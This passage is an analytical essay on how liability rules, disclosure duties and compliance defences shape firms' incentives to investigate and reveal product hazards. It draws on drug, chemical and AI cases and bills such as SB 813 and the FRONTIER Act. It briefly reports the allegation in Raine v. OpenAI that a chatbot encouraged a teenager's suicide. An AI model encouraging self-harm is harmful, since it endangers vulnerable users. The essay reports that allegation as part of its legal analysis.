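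Under negligence, the value of a licence depends on what the court expects of the inventor's rivals. If the court lets them keep the old precaution, they would pay nothing for a licence, because adopting the new method would only raise their costs. If the court requires the new method wherever its benefit exceeds its cost, including the licence fee, each rival must buy a licence at any fee up to 11, because the method prevents 15 of harm and costs 4 more to use. An inventor with one rival then collects 11, spends an extra 4 using the method itself, and keeps 7 of the 22 that society gains. With nine rivals, it keeps 95 of the 110. The inventor's gain is 15 less than society's however many rivals it has, because the 15 of harm prevented in its own operations benefits its victims.

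A supplier that sells safety equipment and runs no risky activity of its own does not face this shortfall. With ten customers, it could collect the full 110. Under negligence, safer methods are therefore more likely to come from suppliers than from the firms that cause the accidents, as long as courts require those firms to buy what the suppliers invent.

A firm that already has a better method must also decide whether to share it. Endres and Friehe (2011), in *Incentives to diffuse advanced abatement technology under environmental liability law*, find that if the technology makes every further step of pollution control cheaper, the firm has the right incentive to share it under strict liability and too little under negligence. Negligence may do better if the technology makes the early steps cheaper and the later ones more expensive.

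An inventor may even want a tougher standard if it hurts competitors more. Suppose rivals can copy the safer method, but it suits their factories badly and costs them 22 to use. The total would be 27, still below the present 30, so a court might require the method. The inventor's costs would rise by 4 and its rivals' by 12. If prices rose as a result, the inventor could profit from an invention that would otherwise have cost it money. The inventor can raise its rivals' costs this way only if a court or regulator applies one standard to the whole industry, rather than basing the standard on each firm's own technology.

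### How withholding would show itself

A firm that withholds a safety method may not be concealing anything about the hazard itself. The clearest sign of withholding would be a working method that the firm never uses, even though it estimates that the method would prevent more harm than it costs. Parchomovsky and Stein predict that firms hold a stock of such inventions, some of them patented. An unused patent is weak evidence by itself, because firms also shelve methods that prove unreliable or too expensive. Internal records would be stronger evidence, for example if they showed that managers stopped a promising project after lawyers warned that courts would come to expect firms to use the result.

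The firm's behaviour under different rules could also reveal its motive. If it uses a safety method where it is strictly liable but not where it only has to meet a standard of care, and the costs and risks are similar, the liability rule is a likely explanation. American product law allows this comparison within a single company, because liability is strict for manufacturing defects but close to negligence for design defects. A firm that responded to these incentives would work hard to catch faulty units but neglect safer designs, unless its customers would pay for them.

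Research that a firm never started leaves no shelved prototype or unused patent as evidence. An investigator would have to compare how much of the firm's research budget went to making existing precautions cheaper with how much went to preventing accidents that can happen despite them.

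## Whether firms record and disclose what they find

A company that investigates must still decide what to write down and whom to tell. If Merck had run the study that Scolnick recommended in 2000 and found that Vioxx caused heart attacks, the report could have mattered in court in several ways.

People who never took Vioxx also have heart attacks, so a patient could not tell from a single heart attack whether the drug had caused it. The study would have helped victims prove the cause of their injuries, and the date on the report would have shown when Merck knew. If Merck had then kept selling the drug without a warning, victims could have sought **punitive damages**, which a court adds to compensation to punish outrageous conduct, including reckless indifference to other people's safety. But if Merck had promptly warned doctors, its lawyers could have used the report as evidence of diligence.

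### What strict liability changes

Under strict liability, victims' compensation doesn't depend on what the company knew or how careful it was, but they must still prove that the product harmed them. Evidence that the company knew of the danger can still lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, expects such evidence to also increase what juries award for pain and suffering.

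In a hypothetical example, a product will cause $100 million in harm if nothing changes. A study would reveal the danger, and the company could then add a warning that cuts the harm to $20 million.

| What the company does | Harm to users | Chance that victims prove the cause | Chance that they then prove fault | Expected damages, strict liability | Expected damages, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
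| Never runs the study | 100 | 10% | 30% | 10 | 3 |
| Runs the study and changes nothing | 100 | 80% | 90% | 80 | 72 |
| Runs the study and adds the warning | 20 | 80% | 5% | 16 | 0.8 |

A company that runs the study and changes nothing faces much higher expected damages under both rules, but for different reasons. If the study proved only what caused the harm, expected damages would rise by 70 under strict liability, from 10 to 80. They would rise by only 21 under negligence, from 3 to 24, because most victims would still fail to prove fault. Proof that the company knew of the danger then adds 48 under negligence and nothing under strict liability.

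Ramakrishnan likewise concludes that strict liability deters investigation more in one respect and negligence does in another. Evidence of cause costs a company more under strict liability, because cause is the main thing victims have to prove under that rule, while evidence of fault costs it more under negligence. Punitive damages narrow the difference for evidence of fault. If courts doubled the award in half of the cases that victims won, the company that changed nothing would expect to pay 120 under strict liability and 108 under negligence.

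The last row of the table weakens the case for strict liability. The company has prevented 80 of harm, yet its expected damages have risen from 10 to 16 because the remaining victims can now prove their claims. Strict liability gave the right incentive in the earlier calculations only because every victim could prove the cause. Here, the study and the warning reduce a strictly liable company's damages only if victims could have proved the cause in more than 16% of cases without the study. Under negligence, the company's damages fall by only 2.2, which is less than many studies would cost.

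The way a company releases a product can also affect the evidence. Ramakrishnan gives the example of an AI developer that could let anyone download a model or offer access through its own servers. The second method is safer and lets the developer log how people use the model. If criminals carry out a cyberattack with a downloaded copy, the victims may never be able to show which model the criminals used, so the riskier release also makes claims harder to prove.

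Ramakrishnan argues that negligence provides a counterweight and strict liability doesn't, because a court applying negligence may find the riskier release careless. But a victim who can't show which model the attackers used will lose under negligence too, so the counterweight works only when someone can trace the attack.

### Why the burden of proving cause rewards ignorance

Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argues that requiring victims to prove causation discourages companies from testing chemicals for slow-acting harms. A victim must show that the product more likely than not caused the illness. If nobody has studied the chemical, the victim cannot show this, and the claim fails under both strict liability and negligence.

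Wagner distinguishes two kinds of gaps in knowledge. Some questions are impractical for science to answer. To show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, for example, researchers would have to dose three million animals and compare them with three million others. Other gaps exist only because nobody has paid for a basic laboratory test. Courts tend to treat both kinds alike and make the victim bear the consequences, although the manufacturer could have filled the second kind cheaply.

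A company that doesn't test can often expect that nobody else will. By 1987, the US government had tested only 308 of the 594 substances nominated by its agencies for animal cancer studies, and each study took about six to eight years. Outside researchers may not even know what a product contains, because manufacturers can protect its composition as a trade secret. Wagner reports that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce. Companies had done little testing, but this figure doesn't show how much more they would have done under a different liability rule. Wagner also blames weak regulation and weak market incentives.

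Companies that test can't rely on the state-of-the-art defence, because not every American state accepts it and the victim's lawyers can often choose where to sue. If a court decides that the testing programme fell slightly short, the company loses the defence and the victim can use the company's adverse findings against it.

Shavell's 1992 result is that strict liability gives companies the right incentive to learn about a risk. Wagner objects that this result mistakenly assumes victims can prove their claims with information from sources other than the company. The objection is strong for common diseases that appear decades after exposure. It is weaker for immediate injuries and for rare diseases linked to a single substance, because victims can often prove the cause of these without the company's research.

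Ignorance doesn't always protect a firm in practice. In *Ferebee v. Chevron Chemical Co.* (1984), a case about the weedkiller paraquat, an appeals court upheld a jury's finding on causation despite limited scientific proof. Wagner suggests that the court's impatience with Chevron's claim of scientific ignorance partly explains the decision. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard, although a county inspector had told the hotel three times that it was breaking safety rules. Nobody knew how they had drowned, but the court ruled for the family. A lifeguard would have been a witness, so the hotel's violation had deprived the family of evidence. A company that never tests its chemical similarly leaves injured people without evidence, but it can't predict whether a court will treat the two situations alike.

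### Making untested products easier to sue over

Wagner would turn this occasional sympathy into a rule that depends on how much testing the manufacturer has done:

1. If it has not done a minimum of testing, the court presumes that its product caused the harm. The victim must show that the testing was inadequate, that exposure to the product was normal or foreseeable, and that the product might have caused a serious harm of this kind. The manufacturer must then prove that it did not.
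2. If it has done the minimum, the victim must prove the cause in the ordinary way.
3. If it has done comprehensive testing and found a low risk, it is immune from liability even if later research shows that the product is harmful. It must also publish the results.

Manufacturers would have five to ten years to prepare. Wagner would like a scientific panel to define the minimum, and suggests that one or two short laboratory studies serve as the minimum until it does.

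The presumption would greatly change the incentives in the earlier example. Suppose it let victims establish the cause in 80% of cases even when the company had not run a study. Under strict liability, the company could then cut its expected damages from 80 to 16 by running the study and adding the warning. Under negligence, the same steps would cut them from 24 to 0.8.

But the rule would give a manufacturer little reason to test beyond the minimum when the first result is worrying. Many courts insist on studies of exposed people as proof, so a manufacturer that stopped after a bad laboratory result would often escape liability. Wagner accepts this weakness in exchange for a clear rule. The cheap test in the earlier calculation had the same weakness, and a company preferred it because it missed some severe hazards. The presumption could also make a manufacturer pay for illnesses that its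 product did not cause, if it could not prove the product was harmless.

The legal scholar Margaret Berger went further in *Eliminating General Causation*, also published in 1997. She would drop the requirement to prove that the product caused the harm. Liability would instead depend on whether the company had failed to develop and share important information about the risk. Ramakrishnan cites Berger on why a corporation may decide that testing and disclosure are against its interests. Berger's proposal would reward research directly, but a court would need a way to decide who should receive damages, since many of the people exposed would have become ill anyway.

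Wagner (2022) returns to the problem 25 years later in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* and argues that liability rules should make corporations rigorously investigate what they have deliberately left unknown. The proposal builds on legal scholar Alexandra Lahav's "knowledge remedy." This kind of remedy can produce the missing evidence, whereas a presumption only makes its absence more expensive.

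### Lawsuits that bring findings to light

Victims may use the record of a company's research to win damages, and the record can also warn other people. Jacob and Shapira (2022), in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules*, defend negligence on this ground. A victim who has to prove fault has reason to find out what the company knew, what precautions it considered and why it rejected them. When this becomes public, customers can avoid risky companies. Negligence can therefore reduce the amount of a dangerous activity, which economists usually regard as an advantage of strict liability.

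Ramakrishnan cites evidence that investigations by injured people's lawyers have helped start some car recalls. Ramakrishnan also cites research suggesting that the damage litigation does to its reputation can deter a company more than the money it has to pay.

These benefits depend on information that has already been recorded. Other companies also learn from the same lawsuits what happens to such records, which may discourage them from keeping any. Whether the benefits outweigh this deterrent probably depends on why a company keeps records. A car maker needs repair and warranty data to run its business, so the risk of a lawsuit is unlikely to stop it collecting them. A twenty-year study of a solvent's effects on factory workers has no comparable everyday use, so a cautious company can decide not to start one.

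It is also unclear how much information would be lost under strict liability. Ramakrishnan points out that victims who don't have to prove fault may still look for it, because proving it can bring punitive damages. Lawyers are already doing so in the first lawsuits over AI chatbots.

In August 2025, the estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot had encouraged him. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that chief executive Sam Altman brought forward the launch of the model GPT-4o to 13 May 2024 to beat Google's Gemini by one day. It also alleges that OpenAI cut months of planned safety evaluation to a week, and that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time for **red teaming**, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.

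OpenAI relies on the same period of testing in its defence. In its answer, filed in November 2025, it says that it tested GPT-4o thoroughly before release, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model passed, as its published safety scorecard shows.

A developer that had done no testing could not make this argument, so the possible defence gives developers a reason to test. But it favours tests they expect their models to pass, because a published score helps the company, while a safety researcher's written objection or an unfinished test helps the family. Internal reviews create the same problem. The complaint in another case alleges that a safety board run jointly by OpenAI and Microsoft approved GPT-4o, and that Microsoft knew OpenAI had cut the testing short. A company that read these complaints only for their legal lessons might hold fewer reviews or record less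 of them in writing.

Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer answered a claim about a model's dangerous behaviour by saying that nobody could have predicted or prevented it. The developers said instead that they had taken reasonable precautions. As long as they defend themselves this way, records of careful testing will be useful to them.

Under one of Ramakrishnan's proposals, a jury could infer negligence without further proof if a model behaved in a clearly unacceptable way, for example by encouraging suicide. This would make testing records more valuable, because a developer with no evidence of careful testing would find it hard to rebut the inference. Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence as the main rule for AI developers, also suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for those that fail to investigate.

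Even if victims get a developer's records into court, they need an expert to explain them. Many independent experts on frontier models used to work for the companies that make them, and some may still own shares in those companies. Testing organisations also depend on the companies for access to the models. Victims may therefore struggle to find a qualified witness willing to testify against a developer.

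Most of these effects depend on the evidence becoming public, and a confidential settlement can prevent that. The economists Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum have studied companies that settle lawsuits to keep secret how harmful their products are. If negligence suits are valuable partly because they warn other customers, as Jacob and Shapira argue, every such settlement reduces that value. The company will pay extra for secrecy, so both it and the victim may gain from a settlement that leaves future customers worse off.

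### Keeping findings with the lawyers

A company can also investigate in a way that keeps the findings out of court. **Legal privilege** protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice, and a related rule protects much of what lawyers prepare for expected litigation. Neither rule protects the underlying facts, but if the only analysis of an accident is in a protected report, a victim may have no practical way to reconstruct it.

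In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) report that insurers may bring in lawyers soon after a cyberattack so that relevant information is harder for opponents in future lawsuits to obtain. The lawyers who oversee the investigation sometimes don't want anyone to record or share which safeguards the company had in place. As a result, insurers can't always tell from their own claims files which safeguards work. Schwarcz and Wolff think greater liability for AI companies could easily have the same result, with insurers helping clients limit liability without making the systems safer.

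Privilege may encourage some research, because a company that would never commission a study for its public files might do so if it expected the results to stay confidential. It could then fix the problems it found. But the protection works best when few people see the report, whereas a repair often requires many engineers to understand what went wrong, and other companies learn nothing from the study. Schwarcz and Wolff's example illustrates these drawbacks, though it doesn't show how many investigations companies would have avoided without privilege.

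Strict liability would remove only part of the reason for secrecy. A company would have to compensate its victims whether or not it had left out a safeguard, so its lawyers would have less reason to hide the omission. They would still want to control any document linking an injury to the product or showing that the company had ignored a known danger.

### When a duty to disclose reduces research

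A government could respond to this secrecy by requiring companies to publish what they learn about their products' risks. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) show in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* why this requirement can backfire.

In their model, a company can pay to find out how dangerous its product is. Buyers know how dangerous such products are on average, but not how dangerous this one is or whether the company has studied it. In the first case, there is no liability, so buyers bear any harm themselves and pay less for a product they believe is dangerous.

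Suppose the product is equally likely to be safer or more dangerous than average. The company will earn 16 if buyers learn that it is safer, 4 if they learn that it is more dangerous, and 9 if they think it is average. (These figures are also invented.)

If the law requires disclosure and companies obey, buyers know that a silent company has done no research, so they treat its product as average. The company earns 9 without a study and expects to earn 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 4 = 10 with one, so the study is worth 1.

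If disclosure is voluntary, the company can publish a good result and hide a bad one. Buyers are only partly suspicious of silence, because some silent companies don't know how dangerous their products are. Suppose a silent company therefore earns a profit of 7. A company that does the study expects to earn 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 7 = 11.5, so the study is worth 11.5 − 7 = 4.5. If the study costs 2, the company will do it only if it is free to hide a bad result.

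A duty to disclose puts companies' knowledge to better use, but it also leads them to do less research. Without the duty, more companies do research, and buyers hear about more of the products that are safer than average. But buyers of the most dangerous products don't learn of the danger, and buyers in general are too suspicious of companies that have done no research. Polinsky and Shavell show that either rule can be better for society, but they could not find a simple condition for telling which one is.

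In the model, this result is the same under negligence. Companies take due care and therefore pay no damages, so buyers still bear the harm and still care about the danger. Polinsky and Shavell assume for simplicity that a company chooses its precautions before it does the research. The findings can then change what people buy but not how carefully the company makes the product, although better precautions were the main benefit of research in the earlier calculations.

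Under strict liability, buyers expect full compensation, so the danger doesn't affect what they will pay. A duty to disclose therefore doesn't change the company's sales or its incentive to do research. Both good and bad findings still affect sales through the price, even if the company never publishes them. A company that discovers a serious danger, for example, will charge more to cover the damages it expects to pay.

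The company may even want to publish bad news if buyers can protect themselves, for example by taking a drug only with meals. Polinsky and Shavell assume in this case that careless buyers lose their right to compensation. Informed buyers will then take sensible precautions, so the company won't have to pay for the accidents those precautions prevent.

This favourable result depends on victims collecting full compensation. Most victims of the slow-acting chemicals that Wagner describes collect nothing. Buyers who understand this will avoid a chemical they believe is dangerous, even if its maker is strictly liable. The maker again has a reason to hide bad results, and publishing them would also help victims prove their claims. A duty to disclose could therefore discourage research under strict liability too, including research on some of the products whose dangers are hardest for anyone else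 to discover.

American chemical regulation required manufacturers to send the government notices with the safety information they held about new chemicals, but did not require them to do research. According to Wagner, only about 17% of these notices contained any information about long-term effects, and manufacturers that avoided looking for harms were likely to escape further regulation. This fits the theory that a duty to disclose discourages research, although there is no comparison with a similar industry that had no such duty.

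Governments could require the research as well as disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell agree that disclosure should be mandatory if a government can perfectly control how much research companies do, but regulators rarely know enough to do that. A company can meet testing requirements and still know nothing about an important hazard. US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider, but not for a heavier one, and don't require them to test how long the brake cables last. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is poisonous.

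A duty to disclose also has to be enforceable. The government must be able to prove that a company knew something it did not publish, which usually means demanding documents and questioning employees under oath. If it seldom does this, companies can treat disclosure as voluntary even though the law requires it.

Voluntary disclosure works only if buyers can believe what a company publishes. Daughety and Reinganum stress that much depends on whether a company can communicate credibly and whether it learns of the danger before or after the sale. A company with a safe product might publish results that an independent laboratory has checked, or signal safety indirectly, for example by charging a price that would be unprofitable for the maker of a dangerous product. A price leaves no test report for a victim's lawyer to find, but buyers can't learn from it what the danger is or how to avoid it.

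### Research after the product is on sale

A company that learns of a danger after the sale has another reason to keep quiet, because disclosure could prompt lawsuits from customers who have already been harmed but don't know why. Nobody had sued Bayer over its cholesterol drug Baycol before the company withdrew it in 2001, although the label already carried a warning. Close to 15,000 lawsuits followed within a year.

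*How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products* (Ben-Shahar, 2005) models how liability can discourage recalls. Juries may treat a recall as an admission of fault, and the company may even have to pay people whose illness had another cause.

Suppose a company has sold one batch of a drug and can earn 25 by selling another of the same size. The drug has a 50% chance of being harmful. If it is, the users of each batch will suffer harm of 100, of which the drug causes 60 and other things, such as poor diet, cause 40. The company is strictly liable. Without a recall, it expects to pay only for the harm the drug caused. After a recall, every earlier user who is ill will sue and win.

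Cancelling the second batch would prevent expected harm of 30 and cost 25, so society would gain 5. But the company expects to lose 0.5 × (60 + 60) − 25 = 35 if it sells the second batch and 0.5 × 100 = 50 if it recalls the drug, so it keeps selling.

A study that established whether the drug was harmful would not change this decision. If the company knew that the drug was harmful, it would lose 120 − 25 = 95 by selling the second batch and 100 by recalling the drug. It would therefore go on selling whatever the study found, so the study is worth nothing to it. But if the study led the company to recall a harmful drug, the recall would prevent harm of 60 at a cost of 25.

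The company would choose the recall if the drug had fewer earlier users. With a first batch a tenth of the size, it would expect to lose 8 by selling the second batch and only 5 by recalling the drug. The longer a company waits, the more past victims a recall can alert, and the less attractive the recall becomes. The assumption that all past victims will sue and win is extreme, but a smaller increase in successful claims would create the same kind of incentive.

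Ben-Shahar uses this result to challenge the New Jersey court's argument in *Beshada* that liability for undiscovered hazards would encourage companies to look for them. The challenge applies to products that many people have already used, but not to research before launch, when there are no past victims for a recall to alert. The law may therefore encourage a company to study a new drug thoroughly and later discourage it from following up the first reports of harm, even though those reports give it a much better idea of what to look for.

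The problem also arises under negligence, where a recall can persuade a court that the company should never have sold the product, even if the decision to sell was reasonable at the time. American common law offers companies that recall a product little protection, because it has no general duty to recall that they could fulfil to escape liability for earlier sales.

In principle, a court could remove the distortion by making the company's liability to earlier users the same whether or not it recalled the product. In the example, the company would pay 60 for the first batch if the drug was harmful, even after a recall. But the court would have to know how much of the harm the drug had caused, which the two sides often dispute. Higher damages for companies that failed to recall a product could also restore the incentive, but the court would have to know which of them had private evidence of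 the danger.

Ben-Shahar therefore considers partial remedies that reduce liability, including changing the rules of evidence. A judge might, for example, bar lawyers from using a recall as proof that the product was defective. That could make a recall less damaging at trial, but it would not stop the publicity that leads earlier customers to sue.

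## Defences for firms that passed the required tests

Legislatures can also create a **compliance defence**, which spares a firm that met the regulator's requirements some or all of the damages it would otherwise owe. The development-risk defence depends instead on what science could have revealed. A compliance defence makes the required tests more valuable to the firm but can make every other test less valuable.

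The defence can take four forms:

- **Full immunity:** victims recover nothing, even if they could prove negligence.
- **A presumption of due care:** the court assumes that the firm was careful unless the victim shows otherwise.
- **No punitive damages:** victims can recover only compensation.
- **Compliance as evidence:** a jury may count compliance in the firm's favour but can still find it negligent. This is the usual rule in American courts.

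### What an optional test is worth

Suppose a product has passed every required test but has a 20% chance of a hidden hazard that would do $100 million of harm. An optional test would reveal the hazard, and a $10 million repair would then prevent the harm. The test is worth 0.2 × ($100 million − $10 million) = $18 million to society, before subtracting its cost.

The firm is liable for negligence. If it skips the test and people are hurt, they have a 60% chance of proving that it should have run the test. If they win, there is a 10% chance that the court adds punitive damages of 100. The firm therefore expects to pay 0.2 × 0.6 × (100 + 10) = 13.2 if it skips the test. If it runs the test, it expects to spend 2 on repairs and pays no damages, so the test is worth 11.2 to the firm.

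| Defence | Chance that victims prove fault if the firm skipped the test | Expected damages without the test | Value of the test to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 13.2 | 11.2 |
| No punitive damages | 60% | 12 | 10 |
| Compliance as evidence | 45% | 9.9 | 7.9 |
| Presumption of due care | 20% | 4.4 | 2.4 |
| Full immunity | 0% | 0 | 0 |

If the test costs 3, society would gain 15 from it, but a firm with a presumption of due care or full immunity wouldn't run it. Whether the presumption has this effect depends on how easily victims can overcome it. Under strict liability, neither the presumption nor evidence of compliance should affect compensation, because victims don't have to prove carelessness. Full immunity would still make the test worthless to the firm.

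An immune firm may have commercial reasons to test. If accidents would eventually expose the hazard and cost the firm 30 in lost sales, the test is worth 0.2 × (30 − 10) = 4. A regulator could also reward extra evidence, for example with faster approval. But its response to bad results may discourage testing. If the firm must report any hazard it finds, and the regulator would then order a repair, an immune firm with no sales at risk expects to lose 2 by testing, plus the cost of the test.

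### Why regulation and liability work better together

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares the two systems on four points, which Faure and colleagues summarise. Regulation is more attractive if the regulator knows more than the firm, if the firm couldn't pay for the harm, or if victims are unlikely to sue. Liability has the advantage that most of its administrative costs arise only after an accident.

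*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983) shows why a government might use both liability and regulation. Firms differ in how much harm they could do, and the regulator can't tell them apart, so it must set one standard for all. A firm knows how much harm it could do, but under liability alone it may take too little care because it might escape a lawsuit or lack the money to pay.

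In Shavell's numerical example, an accident could cost from $10,000 to $100,000, depending on the firm. If firms are not liable, the regulator should require each to spend $86.12 on care, the right amount for a firm that would cause the average harm of $55,000. If firms are also liable, have assets of $80,000 and face a 90% chance of a lawsuit, the best requirement falls to $70, because most firms will choose to spend more than that. If assets fall to $60,000 and the chance of a lawsuit to 50%, liability no longer leads any firm to spend more than the regulator requires, and the best requirement returns to $86.12.

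In the same example, a compliance defence would make the most dangerous firm less careful. With assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of a lawsuit, that firm would spend about $89 on care and cause $14 of expected harm. If spending the required $70 gave it immunity, it would spend no more than that and cause $91 of expected harm. The regulator could raise the requirement back to $86.12, but the safest firms would then spend $17 more than they should to prevent only $8 of harm.

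Shavell's 1984 article argues that complying with regulation should not generally excuse a firm from liability. If it did, no firm would do more than the regulator required, even though some firms pose unusual dangers and should do more.

Charles Kolstad, Thomas Ulen and Gary Johnson reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990). In their model, uncertainty about the court's standard again leads firms to take too little care or too much. A regulatory minimum corrects for too little care, and the minimum can be lower than it would be without liability. It can't stop firms that fear the courts from taking too much care, but a compliance defence could.

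Both models cover how much care a firm takes but leave out spending on research into dangers. The case for keeping liability is stronger when firms can do such research, because a firm that does only what the standard requires may also stop looking for reasons to do more.

### When a defence is justified

A compliance defence is easiest to justify if the regulator already knows most of what there is to know. Shavell gives pasteurising milk as an example of a precaution that a regulator can learn about fairly easily. If a dairy follows the correct procedure, threatening it with damages for failing to study others may achieve little.

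The defence can also prevent firms from duplicating research. If ten firms use the same solvent and each pays 3 for the same study, they spend 30 on knowledge that a regulator could have bought for 3. Faure and colleagues point out that a regulator can do such research once and pass on the results. But any mistake the regulator makes affects every firm.

Excessive liability is another possible reason for such a defence. In the earlier model of uncertain courts, a firm did too much research if it expected courts to fault it more than about 73% of the time for not investigating. A presumption of due care could reduce how often the firm expects to be faulted, but it could also reduce it too far. To choose the right strength, a legislature would need to know how often courts make mistakes.

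These arguments are weak for hazards that nobody has yet found. Firms usually see the first signs of such hazards, and Faure and colleagues doubt that an agency would often search for them itself. They also warn that industry lobbying may keep a regulator from doing the necessary research. If passing the required tests is a defence, firms have two reasons to keep those tests easy, because easy tests save them money and still protect them from liability.

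Fixed tests are a further problem when technology changes quickly. A test designed for last year's product may reveal little about the risks of this year's, yet passing it still protects the firm.

### American drugs, devices and vaccines

Michigan adopted an unusually strong defence for drug makers in 1995. A company was immune if the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved its drug and the drug and its label complied with the approval. The company lost this immunity if it had intentionally withheld or misrepresented information it had to give the FDA, and the FDA would have refused or withdrawn approval had it known the truth. A company that bribed an official also lost its immunity.

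Michigan's exception for withheld information proved hard to use. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks state claims for defrauding the FDA. A federal appeals court then ruled in *Garcia v. Wyeth-Ayerst Laboratories* (2004) that victims could use the exception only if the FDA had found the fraud. Another appeals court disagreed, and in 2008 the Supreme Court split evenly, leaving the question unresolved.

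Michigan's attorney general sued Merck to recover public money spent on Vioxx, but in 2011 the state's court of appeals held that the immunity barred the suit. Michigan repealed the law in 2023.

Even a fully enforceable exception would have done little to encourage research, because it punished a company that found a danger and hid it but not one that never studied the risk.

Federal law treats medical devices and drugs differently. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a case about a balloon catheter that burst during heart treatment, the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on additional state "requirements" blocks most lawsuits over the safety of devices that have passed the FDA's most demanding review. The FDA spends an average of 1,200 hours per application on this review. Victims can still sue a maker for breaking the federal rules, but not for failing to run a safety study that the FDA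 never required.

A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court allowed a lawsuit over a drug label that the FDA had approved. Diana Levine, a musician, had lost part of an arm after an injection of the anti-nausea drug Phenergan. The Court noted that a drug maker can strengthen its warning without waiting for the FDA's permission. It also reasoned that lawsuits can uncover unknown hazards, and that manufacturers know more about their drugs than the FDA, which had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs.

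The argument about lawsuits applies to devices too. The two cases differ mainly in the wording of the statutes, since Congress had expressly overridden state requirements for devices but not for prescription drugs. The decisions are therefore weak evidence about which products need a defence.

Tomas Philipson, Eric Sun and Dana Goldman make the economic case for immunity in *The Effects of Product Liability Exemption in the Presence of the FDA* (2009). They argue that if the FDA already requires more safety than liability would, liability raises prices without making products safer. They test this on the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which sharply reduced vaccine makers' liability in 1988 and pays injured people from a fund financed by a tax on vaccines. They find that after the change, prices fell and safety did not get worse.

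The study is evidence that immunity need not reduce safety under a strict regulator, but it measures the safety of vaccines in use, not how hard manufacturers looked for unknown dangers. The US government also looks for such dangers, by collecting reports of illness after vaccination. Those reports helped reveal that RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, could cause a bowel obstruction, and its maker withdrew it in 1999, about a year after approval. A regulator without a similar system would be less able to replace the research that liability encourages.

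### Offering AI developers protection in exchange for certification

California considered a similar exchange for artificial intelligence. Under the March 2025 version of Senator Jerry McNerney's bill SB 813, the attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, its certification would have been a complete defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct.

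The certificate would have been voluntary, so the immunity would also have been an incentive to do research. A developer that would otherwise have done little testing might have accepted demanding tests to get the immunity. Supporters also argued that independent experts could update safety standards faster than a government agency. The public would have gained only if those tests revealed more than the developer would have found under the threat of lawsuits.

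In its 2025 bill analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee predicted that certified developers would have little economic reason to keep assessing new risks. Companies that used a certified product would have had a reason not to examine it, because knowledge of a danger could help prove intentional misconduct. The committee also feared that competing certifiers would lower their standards to attract clients.

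McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a presumption of due care that a victim could overcome with contrary evidence. Such a presumption adds little to the developer's protection, because someone suing for negligence must already prove that the developer was careless. The change would probably have left the value of an optional test closer to the 7.9 in the table than to the 2.4.

The bill stalled in May 2025 and returned in January 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). By June it had become a plan for a state commission to publish two tiers of AI safety standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The legislature later dropped the commission, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on 9 September 2026.

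The final law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating independent verification organisations, which assess AI risks. Developers don't have to hire these organisations. If a developer is sued, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. California therefore moved from the strongest form of compliance defence to the weakest. The law also rules out liability based solely on failure to meet one of its standards.

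The White House published a legislative framework for AI on 20 March 2026, according to Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape*. In it, the White House asks Congress to override many state AI laws and to shield developers from penalties when other people use their models unlawfully, as Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* explains. If that shield covered damages, a developer would have less reason to study how criminals might misuse its model, even though it may be the only company able to do so before release.

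In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require outside audits of large developers twice a year and protect the auditors from liability, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. It would also override state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) calls it the best federal safety framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but argues that it would do more harm than good because it overrides so much state law.

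The wording of such a clause matters. In *Riegel*, the Supreme Court read "requirements" to include the duties that courts enforce by awarding damages. If Congress used the same word in an AI law, the law might block many negligence suits without mentioning immunity.

Obernolte introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached the House floor by 17 September.

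The immunity provision in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers licensed evaluators, not developers. If a model causes a catastrophe after an evaluator has assessed it, victims can sue the evaluator only for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct, and they need clear and convincing evidence. A careless evaluator would therefore not be liable. An evaluator that followed the rules can't be found to have committed wilful misconduct.

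The government must revoke an evaluator's licence if models the evaluator approved turn out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Running the usual tests is not a defence for an evaluator that missed the danger. This gives evaluators a strong reason to look beyond those tests, provided that the government enforces the rule and they have enough future business to lose.

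### Clauses that give firms a reason to keep looking

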